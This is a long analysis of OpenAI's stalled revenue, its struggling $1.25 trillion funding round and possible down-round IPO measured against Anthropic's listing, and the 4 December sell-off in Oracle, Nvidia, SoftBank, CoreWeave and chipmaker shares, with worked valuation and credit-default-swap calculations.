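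### Could OpenAI delay or renegotiate?

Some payments will probably come due later than planned, even without negotiation. Much of the Oracle capacity doesn't exist yet, and shortages of land, power, chips and buildings are delaying construction. If a data center costing OpenAI $10 billion a year opens six months late, and the contract ties payment to delivery, OpenAI can put off paying $5 billion. That would help while revenue is flat, though it would hurt if customers were waiting for the capacity.

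OpenAI's bargaining position depends largely on whether its suppliers can find other customers. When computing power is scarce, a cloud company can let OpenAI out of part of a contract and sell the capacity to somebody else. Computing power was scarce this autumn. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put supply at about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张. In September, a person with knowledge of OpenAI's figures told The New York Times' DealBook that OpenAI was still very short of computing power.

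There are signs that the shortage is easing. On 3 December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who thought that some AI startups had signed up for more servers than they could use. The article's summary doesn't name OpenAI among them. If the shortage ends, OpenAI could still rent out servers it doesn't need, but for less than it pays for them, and its suppliers would have more reason to hold it to its contracts.

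Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, thinks the large cloud providers face limited near-term risk from their contracts with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers*. He thinks companies that mainly rent out computing power would be more exposed if supply became plentiful, because they depend on expensive financing and continued demand. EconoTimes published this in November, before the stall was public, but his near-term view still seems right because OpenAI has the cash to pay next year's bills.

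OpenAI and Microsoft also set a precedent for changing terms when they revised their agreement in April, though the known changes concern revenue from Azure sales, not the $250 billion commitment. A supplier that has built data centers for OpenAI would presumably rather accept smaller or later payments than have OpenAI stop paying. It would also ask for something in return, such as a longer contract, a higher price or shares.

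### Why OpenAI and its investors disagree

OpenAI says the $130 billion lets it plan for long-term growth. According to 袁心玥, Friar said at the Axios event on 3 December that OpenAI makes revenue so that it can develop AI, rather than investing in AI merely to make revenue. On this view, the cash is there to cover heavy losses. It is enough for 2027 and, in most of the scenarios above, part of 2028, but the later commitments are many times larger than the cash.

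Investors have been doubtful for some time. In July, Hess (2026) noted worries in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that OpenAI's investments were too large. 鲍 reports that some investors attributed the delayed IPO both to public concern about AI's risks and to doubts about whether the market would put a reasonable value on a company that keeps losing money. OpenAI's losses are harder to explain away because Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 杨, so a leading AI company can grow quickly without burning cash on this scale.

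Borrowing is also difficult. Dina, citing the Financial Times, writes that OpenAI plans to use the debt markets, but that loans are expensive because no major agency has given it a credit rating. At an interest rate of 10%, for example, $50 billion of debt would cost $5 billion a year, or a tenth of OpenAI's current annualized revenue. That leaves selling new shares, but OpenAI has had to give investors more time to join a round of only $20 billion, less than half of what it expects to burn this year.

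## Is OpenAI caught in a down-round trap?

OpenAI may well go public at a lower price than its newest investors paid, but that would hurt less than the word "trap" suggests, because those investors have put in only about $11 billion. A listing below $852 billion, the valuation at which OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, would be more serious. That could happen if revenue stays flat through 2027 or if Anthropic's shares lose their recent gains.

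### Pejic's argument

A down round is a sale of new shares at a lower price than in the company's previous completed funding round. Pejic, who writes about technology and finance, argued in an opinion article for Fortune on 4 December that OpenAI is heading for one. The argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic's IPO gave investors a public price to compare OpenAI with.
2. OpenAI compares badly. It had $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter against Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating loss was 24 times as large.
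3. Investors would therefore choose OpenAI over Anthropic only at a heavy discount, so an OpenAI IPO would probably come nowhere near $1.25 trillion.
4. A low valuation would leave OpenAI with comparatively little cash in a business that needs a lot of it, and would damage its standing as a leader in AI.
5. If OpenAI stays private instead, it can't raise money from the public, as Anthropic now can.

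The first two steps are mostly right. The factor of 24 is correct but not very informative, because Anthropic's loss was so close to zero that a small change in it would change the factor a lot. Comparing each loss with revenue is more useful. OpenAI lost $1.35 for every dollar it took in, and Anthropic lost 3 cents.

The other three steps depend on what investors have paid for OpenAI so far, what they now pay for Anthropic, and how much money an IPO at a low valuation would raise.

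### What have investors paid for OpenAI?

A pre-money valuation is what a company is considered worth before a new investment, and a post-money valuation adds that investment. March's $852 billion valuation was post-money, and the pre-money figure was $730 billion. The $1.25 trillion valuation is pre-money, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). If OpenAI raises the full $20 billion, its post-money valuation will be $1.27 trillion.

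| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI raises $122 billion | $852 billion post-money |
| September | OpenAI seeks at least $30 billion | $1.4 trillion pre-money |
| 22 October | OpenAI lowers the price and still hopes for up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion pre-money |
| 6 November | Investors wire $11 billion, with up to $9 billion to follow | $1.25 trillion pre-money |
| 1 December | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has given investors more time to fill a $20 billion round | $1.25 trillion pre-money |

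The October price cut looks less dramatic given that it brought OpenAI down to roughly what investors had already offered. In September, they were offering $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). The worse news for the company is that it then couldn't find enough buyers at the lower price.

The October correction of OpenAI's revenue may be one reason. 凤凰网 divided the $1.4 trillion valuation by annualized revenue of $70 billion and got a multiple of 20. With the correct figure of $50 billion, the multiple was 28, and cutting the valuation to $1.25 trillion only reduced it to 25. An investor who had liked the deal at 20 times revenue would have wanted a valuation of $1 trillion.

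Bloomberg's sources said on 6 November that investors had wired the $11 billion that day, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from four days earlier that OpenAI had raised less than half of the original $30 billion. CNBC put the total at $15 billion on 12 November, according to a social media post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), but the Financial Times still gave about $11 billion in December. CNBC may have included money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

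Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, gives a full account of the Financial Times's report. Investors doubted the valuation and worried about how much cash OpenAI needed. A financial adviser said that not one wealthy client had shown interest in the round and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting". Two investors thought OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood towards AI improved. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, adds that investors were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances. An investor who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic told the newspaper that OpenAI was "the biggest loser" from Anthropic's IPO.

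All this happened two days before the Journal reported the stall, so the public news has since worsened. Nobody has reported what OpenAI told the November investors about its October sales.

The drop from $122 billion in March to $11 billion in November also exaggerates how much enthusiasm has faded. According to Fast Company Middle East, Amazon committed about $50 billion in March, and Nvidia and SoftBank about $30 billion each. That leaves about $12 billion from everyone else, close to the November total. The new round is small mainly because no company has committed tens of billions. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing power or chips, which gives them a reason to invest that an ordinary fund doesn't have.

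### Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. The press has given three different totals for the money it raised. The highest, $119.5 billion, is the most complete. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) breaks it down into $93.5 billion from the IPO and $26 billion from a private sale to seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Pejic's $107 billion seems to omit the extra shares that banks can usually sell when demand is strong. Landymore's $81 billion is the basic IPO alone. (Anthropic's annualized revenue in October was also $81 billion, which is a coincidence.)

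The shares have swung widely since. They fell 8.5% on the second day, when anyone who had bought at the first opening bell was already down a fifth, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic's $83 IPO*. Anthropic ended that week worth $1.6 trillion, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, reported. The later prices come from EconoTimes and, for 4 December, from Forlini, who put the shares about 45% above the offer price:

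| Date | Share price | Approximate value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 20 November | $89 | $1.6 trillion |
| 24 November | $82 | $1.5 trillion |
| 1 December | above $110 | $2.0 trillion |
| 4 December | $120 | $2.2 trillion |

This is a problem for Pejic's argument, which relies on the IPO having been a mild disappointment. Some investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, and Pejic writes that only a wild, sustained rally would have shown that the market could bear a second and more speculative AI listing. On the day the article appeared, Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion after rising by almost half in ten days, which is a wild rally but too recent to call sustained.

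Part of the rise may also have little to do with what investors think of AI. Pejic attributes some of it to Anthropic's inclusion in a large stock index. Funds that track an index have to buy shares in every company in it, whatever the price, and that demand ends once they have bought them.

### When would an IPO be a down round?

OpenAI's last completed round is still the one in March. The $1.25 trillion price is from a round that hasn't closed, so a listing at $1 trillion would technically be a down round only if that round closes first. But the investors who wired $11 billion have already paid the higher price, and they would lose money on a listing at $1 trillion whether or not anyone else joins the round.

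Suppose that one OpenAI share cost $100 in November. Ignoring the few shares that OpenAI has issued in between, the same share cost about $68 in March, and different IPO valuations would have these effects:

| Valuation before the IPO money | Share price | March investors | November investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | $112 | +64% | +12% |
| $1.1 trillion | $88 | +29% | −12% |
| $930 billion | $74 | +9% | −26% |
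| $750 billion | $60 | −12% | −40% |

So in an IPO at $930 billion to $1.1 trillion, people who own less than 1% of OpenAI would lose money, while those who bought about 14% of it in March would gain. The March investors might still be disappointed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026) quotes one who had backed both companies and had to assume an IPO at $1.2 trillion or more to justify buying in that round. That would be a gain of at least 41%, compared with 9% at $930 billion.

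### What does a down round do?

Private investors often negotiate protection against a falling share price. They usually hold preferred shares, which convert into ordinary shares at an IPO. If the company later sells new shares for less than they paid, their preferred shares convert into more ordinary shares, which leaves the other shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

The harshest version is a full ratchet, which treats the investors as if they had paid the new, lower price. In the $100 example, $11 billion bought 110 million shares in November. If OpenAI then listed at $74 a share, a full ratchet would raise that to 149 million.

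A weighted average is much more common. It lowers the investors' price only a little if the company sells few cheap shares and a lot if it sells many:

new price = old price × (*A* + *B*) / (*A* + *C*)

*A* is the number of shares before the sale, *B* is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and *C* is the number the company sells. At $100 a share, OpenAI would have about 12.6 billion shares. If it raised $74 billion at $74 a share, it would sell 1 billion shares, while the same money would have bought 740 million at the old price. The November investors' price would fall from $100 to about $98, giving them only 2% more shares.

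Neither version would dilute OpenAI's other shareholders much. Even the full ratchet would create only 39 million extra shares, or 0.3% of the company, because the November round is so small. The March round is 11 times as large. If its investors also have a full ratchet and OpenAI lists at $60 a share, they would get about 240 million extra shares, or nearly 2% of the company. That is still survivable, but the share price would also have fallen by 40% since November.

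Besides getting extra shares, some investors may have contracts that let them refuse to convert their preferred shares unless the IPO price is above a certain minimum. A company that wants to list below that price has to offer them something to convert. This can give an investor with 1% of the shares much more influence than the size of its stake suggests.

It isn't publicly known which of these rights OpenAI's investors have. Published accounts give the round's price, approximate size and likely participants, such as the investment firm Coatue and Abu Dhabi's MGX, but don't describe any investor protections. OpenAI filed its IPO documents confidentially in June and will have to describe any such rights when it makes the documents public.

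A lower share price would also affect OpenAI's staff, who receive part of their pay in shares. To give an employee $1 million in stock, OpenAI needs 10,000 shares at $100 but about 13,500 at $74, so it would have to either give away a larger part of the company or pay people less. Employees who joined in November would have lost about a quarter of their stock's value. This may be a bigger problem than the ratchets, because OpenAI's researchers can get jobs at Anthropic.

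Companies do recover from down rounds. The payments company Square sold shares at $9 in its 2015 IPO, although private investors had paid $15.46 about a year earlier. Some of those investors had a ratchet, so they received extra shares. Square's shares rose 45% on their first day of trading, and the down round did the company little lasting harm. But Square needed far less cash than OpenAI, which plans to burn $40 billion over the next year.

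### What would OpenAI be worth at Anthropic's multiple?

Pejic doesn't calculate what OpenAI would be worth on the stock market. The simplest way is to multiply OpenAI's annualized revenue by Anthropic's ratio of value to annualized revenue. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its IPO and had annualized revenue of $81 billion in October, a ratio of 18.5. At 45% above the offer price, the ratio is about 27. With $50 billion in annualized revenue, OpenAI would be worth about $930 billion at the first ratio and $1.34 trillion at the second.

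OpenAI's target was far too high based on Anthropic's offer price, but slightly too low based on Anthropic's share price on 4 December. Each $10 rise in that share price adds about $110 billion to the valuation this comparison gives OpenAI, even if nothing changes at OpenAI.

The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one way, because Anthropic counts partner sales gross. Anthropic's net run rate is probably about $75 billion, which raises its multiples to 20 and 29. The adjustment could be larger. The Irish Times reported that Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in April that Anthropic was overstating its revenue by about $8 billion. Subtracting $8 billion today would give $73 billion. But Anthropic has grown a lot since April, so if Dresser was right, the overstatement is probably larger now. Dresser did, however, have an interest in making a competitor look smaller.

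OpenAI's losses pull the other way. A buyer of OpenAI shares has to help pay for years of losses before the company earns anything, while Anthropic already takes in more cash than it spends. OpenAI's July forecast put its cash burn at $278 billion over five years. After this year's $45 billion, that leaves $233 billion, and a crude way to allow for it is to subtract it from the company's value:

| Method | Anthropic at its offer price | Anthropic on 4 December |
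|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's multiple as reported | $930 billion | $1.34 trillion |
| After adjusting for gross reporting | $1.0 trillion | $1.45 trillion |
| After also subtracting OpenAI's expected burn | $770 billion | $1.22 trillion |

The last row probably subtracts too much. Losses in 2030 matter less than losses today, and some of the money will buy data centers and chips that keep part of their value. But the forecast assumes OpenAI's revenue will reach $350 billion in 2030, and if revenue falls short, the burn will be larger.

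The calculation also compares OpenAI's revenue at the end of November with Anthropic's at the end of October. If Anthropic grew by another 14% in November, its run rate is now about $92 billion. Its reported multiple on 4 December would then be about 24, which would value OpenAI at $1.18 trillion before any other adjustment.

The larger weakness is that all of these numbers are based on valuing OpenAI as if it were growing as fast as Anthropic. Investors pay 27 times revenue for Anthropic because they expect its revenue to be much larger in a few years. A company whose revenue has stopped growing shouldn't get the same multiple, even if it loses no money.

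For this reason, forecasts of next year's revenue are a better basis for comparison. 虎嗅网's *警惕OpenAI，成为AI产业下一个"大雷"* (2026) compares the two companies using analysts' forecasts of $135 billion to $137 billion for Anthropic in 2027 and OpenAI's own forecast of $105 billion. It finds that OpenAI is more expensive, at 11.9 times next year's revenue against 11.2 for Anthropic. But it puts Anthropic's value on 1 December at $1.52 trillion, which is inconsistent with a share price above $110. At the correct value of about $2 trillion, Anthropic's multiple is nearly 15, so OpenAI is cheaper.

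OpenAI is cheaper only if it meets its forecast, though, and that now looks difficult. With $136 billion as Anthropic's revenue for 2027, OpenAI would be worth these amounts:

| OpenAI's revenue in 2027 | Anthropic at its offer price | Anthropic on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (no growth) | $550 billion | $800 billion |
| $75 billion | $830 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $105 billion (OpenAI's forecast) | $1.16 trillion | $1.68 trillion |

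To justify a $1.25 trillion valuation, OpenAI needs about $78 billion of revenue in 2027 if investors value it at the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic at its current share price, or about $113 billion using Anthropic's offer price. With no growth, OpenAI would be worth less than in March using either price, even before any deduction for its losses. Pejic's conclusion is therefore right if the stall lasts and Anthropic's shares fall back, but wrong if OpenAI gets most of the way to its forecast and Anthropic's shares hold up.

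### How much cash would a cheap IPO raise?

Pejic's fourth step, that a poor valuation would leave OpenAI with comparatively little cash, is the weakest. Anthropic sold about 8% of itself in the IPO and the private sale. If OpenAI did the same, it would raise $100 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $74 billion at $930 billion, and $60 billion at $750 billion. Even $60 billion is three times the private round it is struggling to fill and more than it plans to burn in 2027.

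OpenAI could also sell more shares. To raise $100 billion at a $930 billion valuation, it would have to sell about 11% of the company instead of 8%. Its existing owners wouldn't like that, but another 3% is a small share to give up for enough money to cover two and a half years of planned cash burn. It is less certain that investors would buy into an IPO of that size within months of Anthropic's, though a lower share price would make them more likely to.

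Pejic also writes that cash often leads directly to better models, but OpenAI's results don't fit this well. The company spent about $23.5 billion in the third quarter, including stock pay, compared with about $17.6 billion at Anthropic, but had to hold back its next flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed an internal safety evaluation.

The fifth step is stronger. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, more than Anthropic's IPO and private sale combined, so a private company can raise that much, but it's hard to do often. Startups worldwide raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the data company Crunchbase that 虎嗅网 cites, and OpenAI and Anthropic together received 43% of it. OpenAI's March round was equal to almost a quarter of the total. Interest rates are also rising, as Pejic notes, which makes investors less willing to wait years for a profit.

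### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's executives deny that they need the money urgently. They point to the $130 billion on the balance sheet, and Friar has called the current round unplanned and opportunistic. At a Semafor event on 16 November, she said that it began when investors got in touch after a well-known publication wrongly reported that OpenAI was raising money (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO*). Bloomberg's sources gave a partly similar account in September, saying that investors were driving the deal, according to 凤凰网.

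This is a plausible account of how the round started, but it explains the later events less well. A company that takes money only because investors offer it doesn't need to lower its price, extend its deadline or pressure anyone.

OpenAI also says it can choose when to list. In September, Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", and in November he spoke of "real downsides to being public" while the industry is volatile and OpenAI faces big decisions about safety. According to Faisal, the company originally expected to list this year and now aims for the first half of 2027. PitchBook's *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026), an analyst note from the second quarter, calls mid- to late 2027 more realistic, because investors would first want several more quarters of clean execution. OpenAI has instead missed an internal forecast by nearly 20%.

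OpenAI has enough cash to wait through 2027, but waiting helps only if revenue starts growing again. A stall takes time to show up in quarterly revenue, so the fourth-quarter accounts will probably still look good. American rules would let OpenAI list until about mid-May without adding first-quarter accounts to its prospectus. But investors would ask about the latest months anyway, and Anthropic set an example by adding its third-quarter results a week after publishing its prospectus.

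Friar's best argument is that Anthropic's listing is good for OpenAI, and events since have supported it more than Pejic allows. On the simplest multiple, Anthropic's share price implied a value for OpenAI of about $910 billion on 24 November and $1.34 trillion ten days later. Anthropic's success also shows fund managers that an AI company can come close to making a profit, which OpenAI's accounts could not have shown them. But OpenAI benefits only while Anthropic's shares stay high, and it has no control over them.

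At the same event, an interviewer asked Altman whether OpenAI could end up like Lyft, the ride-hailing company that fell far behind Uber. "That is not a worry," he said. The comparison is a strange one to use against OpenAI, since Lyft listed before Uber. *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Financial Times also raised the comparison in December, but thought it was too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry.

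## Why did other companies' shares fall?

The report about OpenAI's revenue was probably the main reason that shares in SoftBank, Oracle and companies that rent out AI computing power fell on 4 December. It was only part of the reason for the fall in Nvidia's shares, because the chipmaker had serious problems of its own that day.

### The losses on 4 December

Shares of the technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell more than 3.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). But with an hour of trading left, more companies in the index had risen than fallen, as the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported. So investors were selling AI shares in particular.

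The table compares the closing moves with those of 8 October, when the corrected figure for OpenAI's revenue came out. The October figures are from Wheatley. The December figures are from Xinhua, The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) and Deutscher's *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (2026). Oracle's December figure is from 自由時報's *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (2026).

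| | 8 October | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −8% | −12% |
| Oracle | −5.5% | more than −9% |
| AMD | −4% | −8.0% |
| Broadcom | −4% | −7.8% |
| Nvidia | −2.9% | −7.8% |
| Intel | −5.3% | −7% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.25% | −2.37% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −1.47% |

Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, closed down 7% in Tokyo. South Korea's Kospi index lost about 5% and Japan's Nikkei 2.7%, while London's FTSE 100, which contains few technology companies, rose 0.5%.

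These were large one-day losses, but AI shares had been swinging widely for weeks. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297, almost the same level as a week earlier, on 27 November, when Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the index was on course for its worst November since 2008.

Anthropic's shares closed up 4% despite the wider fall, according to Deutscher. Early in the afternoon they were down 1%, after briefly reaching their highest price since the IPO, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). Both reports can be right, because the price could easily have risen in the last two hours.

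Anthropic's shares had fallen along with Nvidia's in an earlier AI sell-off, on 24 November (Choe, 2026, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*). The difference this time suggests that some investors thought OpenAI was losing business to Anthropic, not that demand for AI was weakening everywhere.

But other news could by itself explain Anthropic's 4% rise. The evening before, Inquisitr had reported that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 index and that funds were expected to buy about $6 billion of its shares as a result. That was more than 4% of the shares sold in the IPO, which were worth roughly $135 billion by then.

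### Nvidia's late accounts

American companies have to file a detailed quarterly report, called a 10-Q, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Nvidia's was due on 4 December. That morning the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline. The shares fell as much as 8% in early trading, erasing about $330 billion of the company's value, according to *Nvidia Shares Slide 8% as It Is Expected to Miss Its 10-Q* (Faisal, 2026).

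Nvidia confirmed the delay to its quarterly report after the market closed. It admitted a "material weakness" in its internal controls, meaning a flaw that could let a significant accounting error go unnoticed. Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) reports that the company had not missed a quarterly deadline since 2006 and that its board is investigating chief executive Jensen Huang. The day before, senators had questioned Huang about Nvidia chips that ended up in China.

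Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, thought the delay was probably harmless and came from adding Huang's testimony to the report. Luria said investors would worry more if Nvidia had to correct earlier accounts, but Nvidia says the weakness caused no errors in them.

Analysts also offered other explanations. Russ Mould of the investment company AJ Bell said warnings that week to upgrade encryption quickly had "unsettled markets" before the OpenAI report made things worse. Kathleen Brooks of the broker XTB mentioned fears of higher interest rates as well as worries about AI, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026).

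Interest rates are a poor explanation for that day's losses, though. American employers had unexpectedly cut 6,000 jobs in November, so traders expected fewer rate increases in 2027 and bond yields fell. Lower yields usually help technology shares, because much of the companies' expected profit is many years away.

### What the order of events shows

The Wall Street Journal published its story on Thursday evening in New York, which was Friday morning in Tokyo. SoftBank's shares were up 15% early in the session but finished 7% down, a drop of about 19% within a few hours. The Tokyo market closed at about 1:30 a.m. New York time, hours before Semafor's report, so the Nvidia filing can't have caused the fall.

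Huang's Senate hearing can't easily explain SoftBank's reversal either, because SoftBank's shares rose at first even though the hearing had taken place before the Tokyo market opened. But the hearing could have contributed to the losses in South Korea. In the Guardian article that Slashdot quotes, Chris Beauchamp, an analyst at the trading platform IG, blamed both the hearing and OpenAI's revenue.

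Oracle's shares also fell early, and were down 5.8% five minutes after trading began in New York, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文股价跌5.8% 因OpenAI据报未达第四季度内部营收目标* (2026). That was well over half of the day's loss. Semafor's report may have been out by then, since the accounts give no more exact time than Friday morning. But a late filing by Nvidia is little reason to sell Oracle's shares.

It's harder to tell how much of Nvidia's December fall came from its own problems. October offers a rough comparison, because Nvidia had no filing problem on the day OpenAI's revenue figure was corrected. Shares in the other five companies in the table fell 1.3 to 2 times as much in December as in October. If Nvidia's had done the same, they would have lost about 4% to 6%. They lost 7.8%, so perhaps 2 to 4 percentage points came from Nvidia's own problems.

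This estimate probably attributes too much of the losses to OpenAI. Nvidia is so large that bad news about it can lead funds to sell chip shares in general, and this may have caused some of the losses at AMD, Broadcom and Intel. The October losses weren't all due to OpenAI either, since the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 had opened lower before the Financial Times published the corrected figure.

Futures for American technology shares (contracts that indicate where the market will open) rebounded by the morning after the October scare, Euronews reported. The December report was worse news for suppliers because it suggested that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, whereas the October correction changed how people counted that revenue. It isn't yet known whether shares will recover as fast this time, because 4 December was a Friday and markets are closed over the weekend.

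### Oracle's contract and its debt

Oracle has the most to lose if OpenAI can't pay for its plans. To fulfill its $300 billion contract with OpenAI, Oracle has to borrow for data centers and chips before OpenAI pays to use them, according to 虎嗅网.

If Oracle borrows $10 billion for a data center at 9% interest, it owes its lenders $900 million a year from the start. It still owes that amount if OpenAI begins paying a year late or wants only half of the capacity.

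According to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%*, there is little risk to Oracle's sales over the next 12 months but more doubt about its target of $225 billion for the 2030 financial year. If OpenAI's contract runs for five years, it is worth about $60 billion a year, more than a quarter of that target.

Oracle's shares have lost half their value this year. On 4 December they closed below $100 for the first time since May 2023. Hours earlier, Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, had said that relying on OpenAI could prove to be "one of the worst decisions in business history" (Phillips, 2026, *'One of the Worst Decisions in Business History,' Says 'Big Short' Investor*).

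Some of Oracle's bondholders are also suing it, accusing the company of hiding its OpenAI risk when it sold them the bonds. *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026) reported on the morning of 3 December that a Manhattan judge had refused to dismiss the case. That was before the Journal's story, so the ruling is unlikely to have caused the next day's fall.

### The cost of insuring Oracle's debt

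A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and if the company defaults, the seller covers the loss. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. On 4 December the fee for five years of protection on Oracle's debt rose by 21 basis points to a record 385, so insuring $10 million of bonds cost about $385,000 a year.

The fee also gives a rough idea of how likely traders think a default is:

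yearly chance of default ≈ fee / (1 − share of the debt that lenders recover)

Traders usually assume that lenders recover 40% of what they are owed after a default. With a fee of 3.85%, the chance of default is about 6.4% a year, or 28% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers want to be paid extra for taking the risk.

| Date | Fee in basis points | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied chance of default in five years |
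|---|---|---|---|
| July | 198 | $198,000 | 15% |
| Late November | 356 | $356,000 | 26% |
| 3 December | 364 | $364,000 | 27% |
| 4 December | 385 | $385,000 | 28% |

The July figure comes from 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, and the late November figure comes from 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026). The two figures may come from different data providers, so small differences between them mean little.

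But only about a ninth of the rise since July happened on 4 December, so the OpenAI report made an existing fear only slightly worse. 赵 lists earlier reasons for concern, including Oracle's negative free cash flow and S&P's cut of its credit rating to BBB−. A cut of one more step would make its bonds "junk", which many funds aren't allowed to hold. Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in a major index of safer corporate debt, more than any other company outside finance, so a forced sale would affect the whole bond market.

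Borrowing is also getting more expensive for Oracle. The yield on its bonds due in 2036 reached 8.91%, while the US government paid about 5% to borrow for ten years. 虎嗅网 reports that in September, lenders to one of Oracle's data center projects in New Mexico were offering to sell parts of an $18 billion loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar.

In the three months to early December, the extra interest that investors demand on Oracle's bonds rose by 178 basis points, compared with a median of 15 for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is nearly as large as Oracle's, so contract size alone doesn't explain the difference. The four companies make far more money from their other businesses than Oracle does, so they depend less on OpenAI to repay what they borrow.

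### SoftBank, CoreWeave and the chipmakers

SoftBank borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares in August and sold $11.1 billion of high-yield bonds in September to help pay for its investment in the company, according to 虎嗅网. The loan against shares can become a problem long before OpenAI runs out of money. For example, a lender is well protected when shares worth $25 billion back a $10 billion loan, but if their value falls to $15 billion, it may demand cash or more shares. SoftBank might then have to sell other assets to raise the cash.

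SoftBank's shares may also have fallen so sharply because they are one of the few ways to invest indirectly in OpenAI through the stock market, and investors can sell them within seconds of bad news.

CoreWeave buys AI chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents them out. In 2025 it announced contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion. Shares in its competitors Nebius and Iren fell by 11%, nearly as much as CoreWeave's, although the largest contracts they announced that year were with Microsoft. Investors therefore seem to have worried about the whole business of renting out computing power. Any surplus capacity that OpenAI rented out would lower prices for all three companies.

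Expected chip sales explain far more of Nvidia's 8% fall than its March investment in OpenAI does. Oracle and CoreWeave buy Nvidia's chips partly to serve OpenAI, and they would order fewer if they expected OpenAI to cut back. The investment is less than 1% of Nvidia's value of roughly $4 trillion, so even losing all of it would hardly justify a fall that large.

AMD and Broadcom depend more directly on OpenAI's expansion. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and to develop 10 gigawatts of its own with Broadcom, over several years. But Broadcom also helps Google design its AI chips, so it could make up for some lost OpenAI orders if Google needed more chips. Nvidia could likewise sell more to OpenAI's competitors. A stall at OpenAI would therefore hurt the chipmakers less if OpenAI's customers were buying AI from someone else than if they were using less of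 it.
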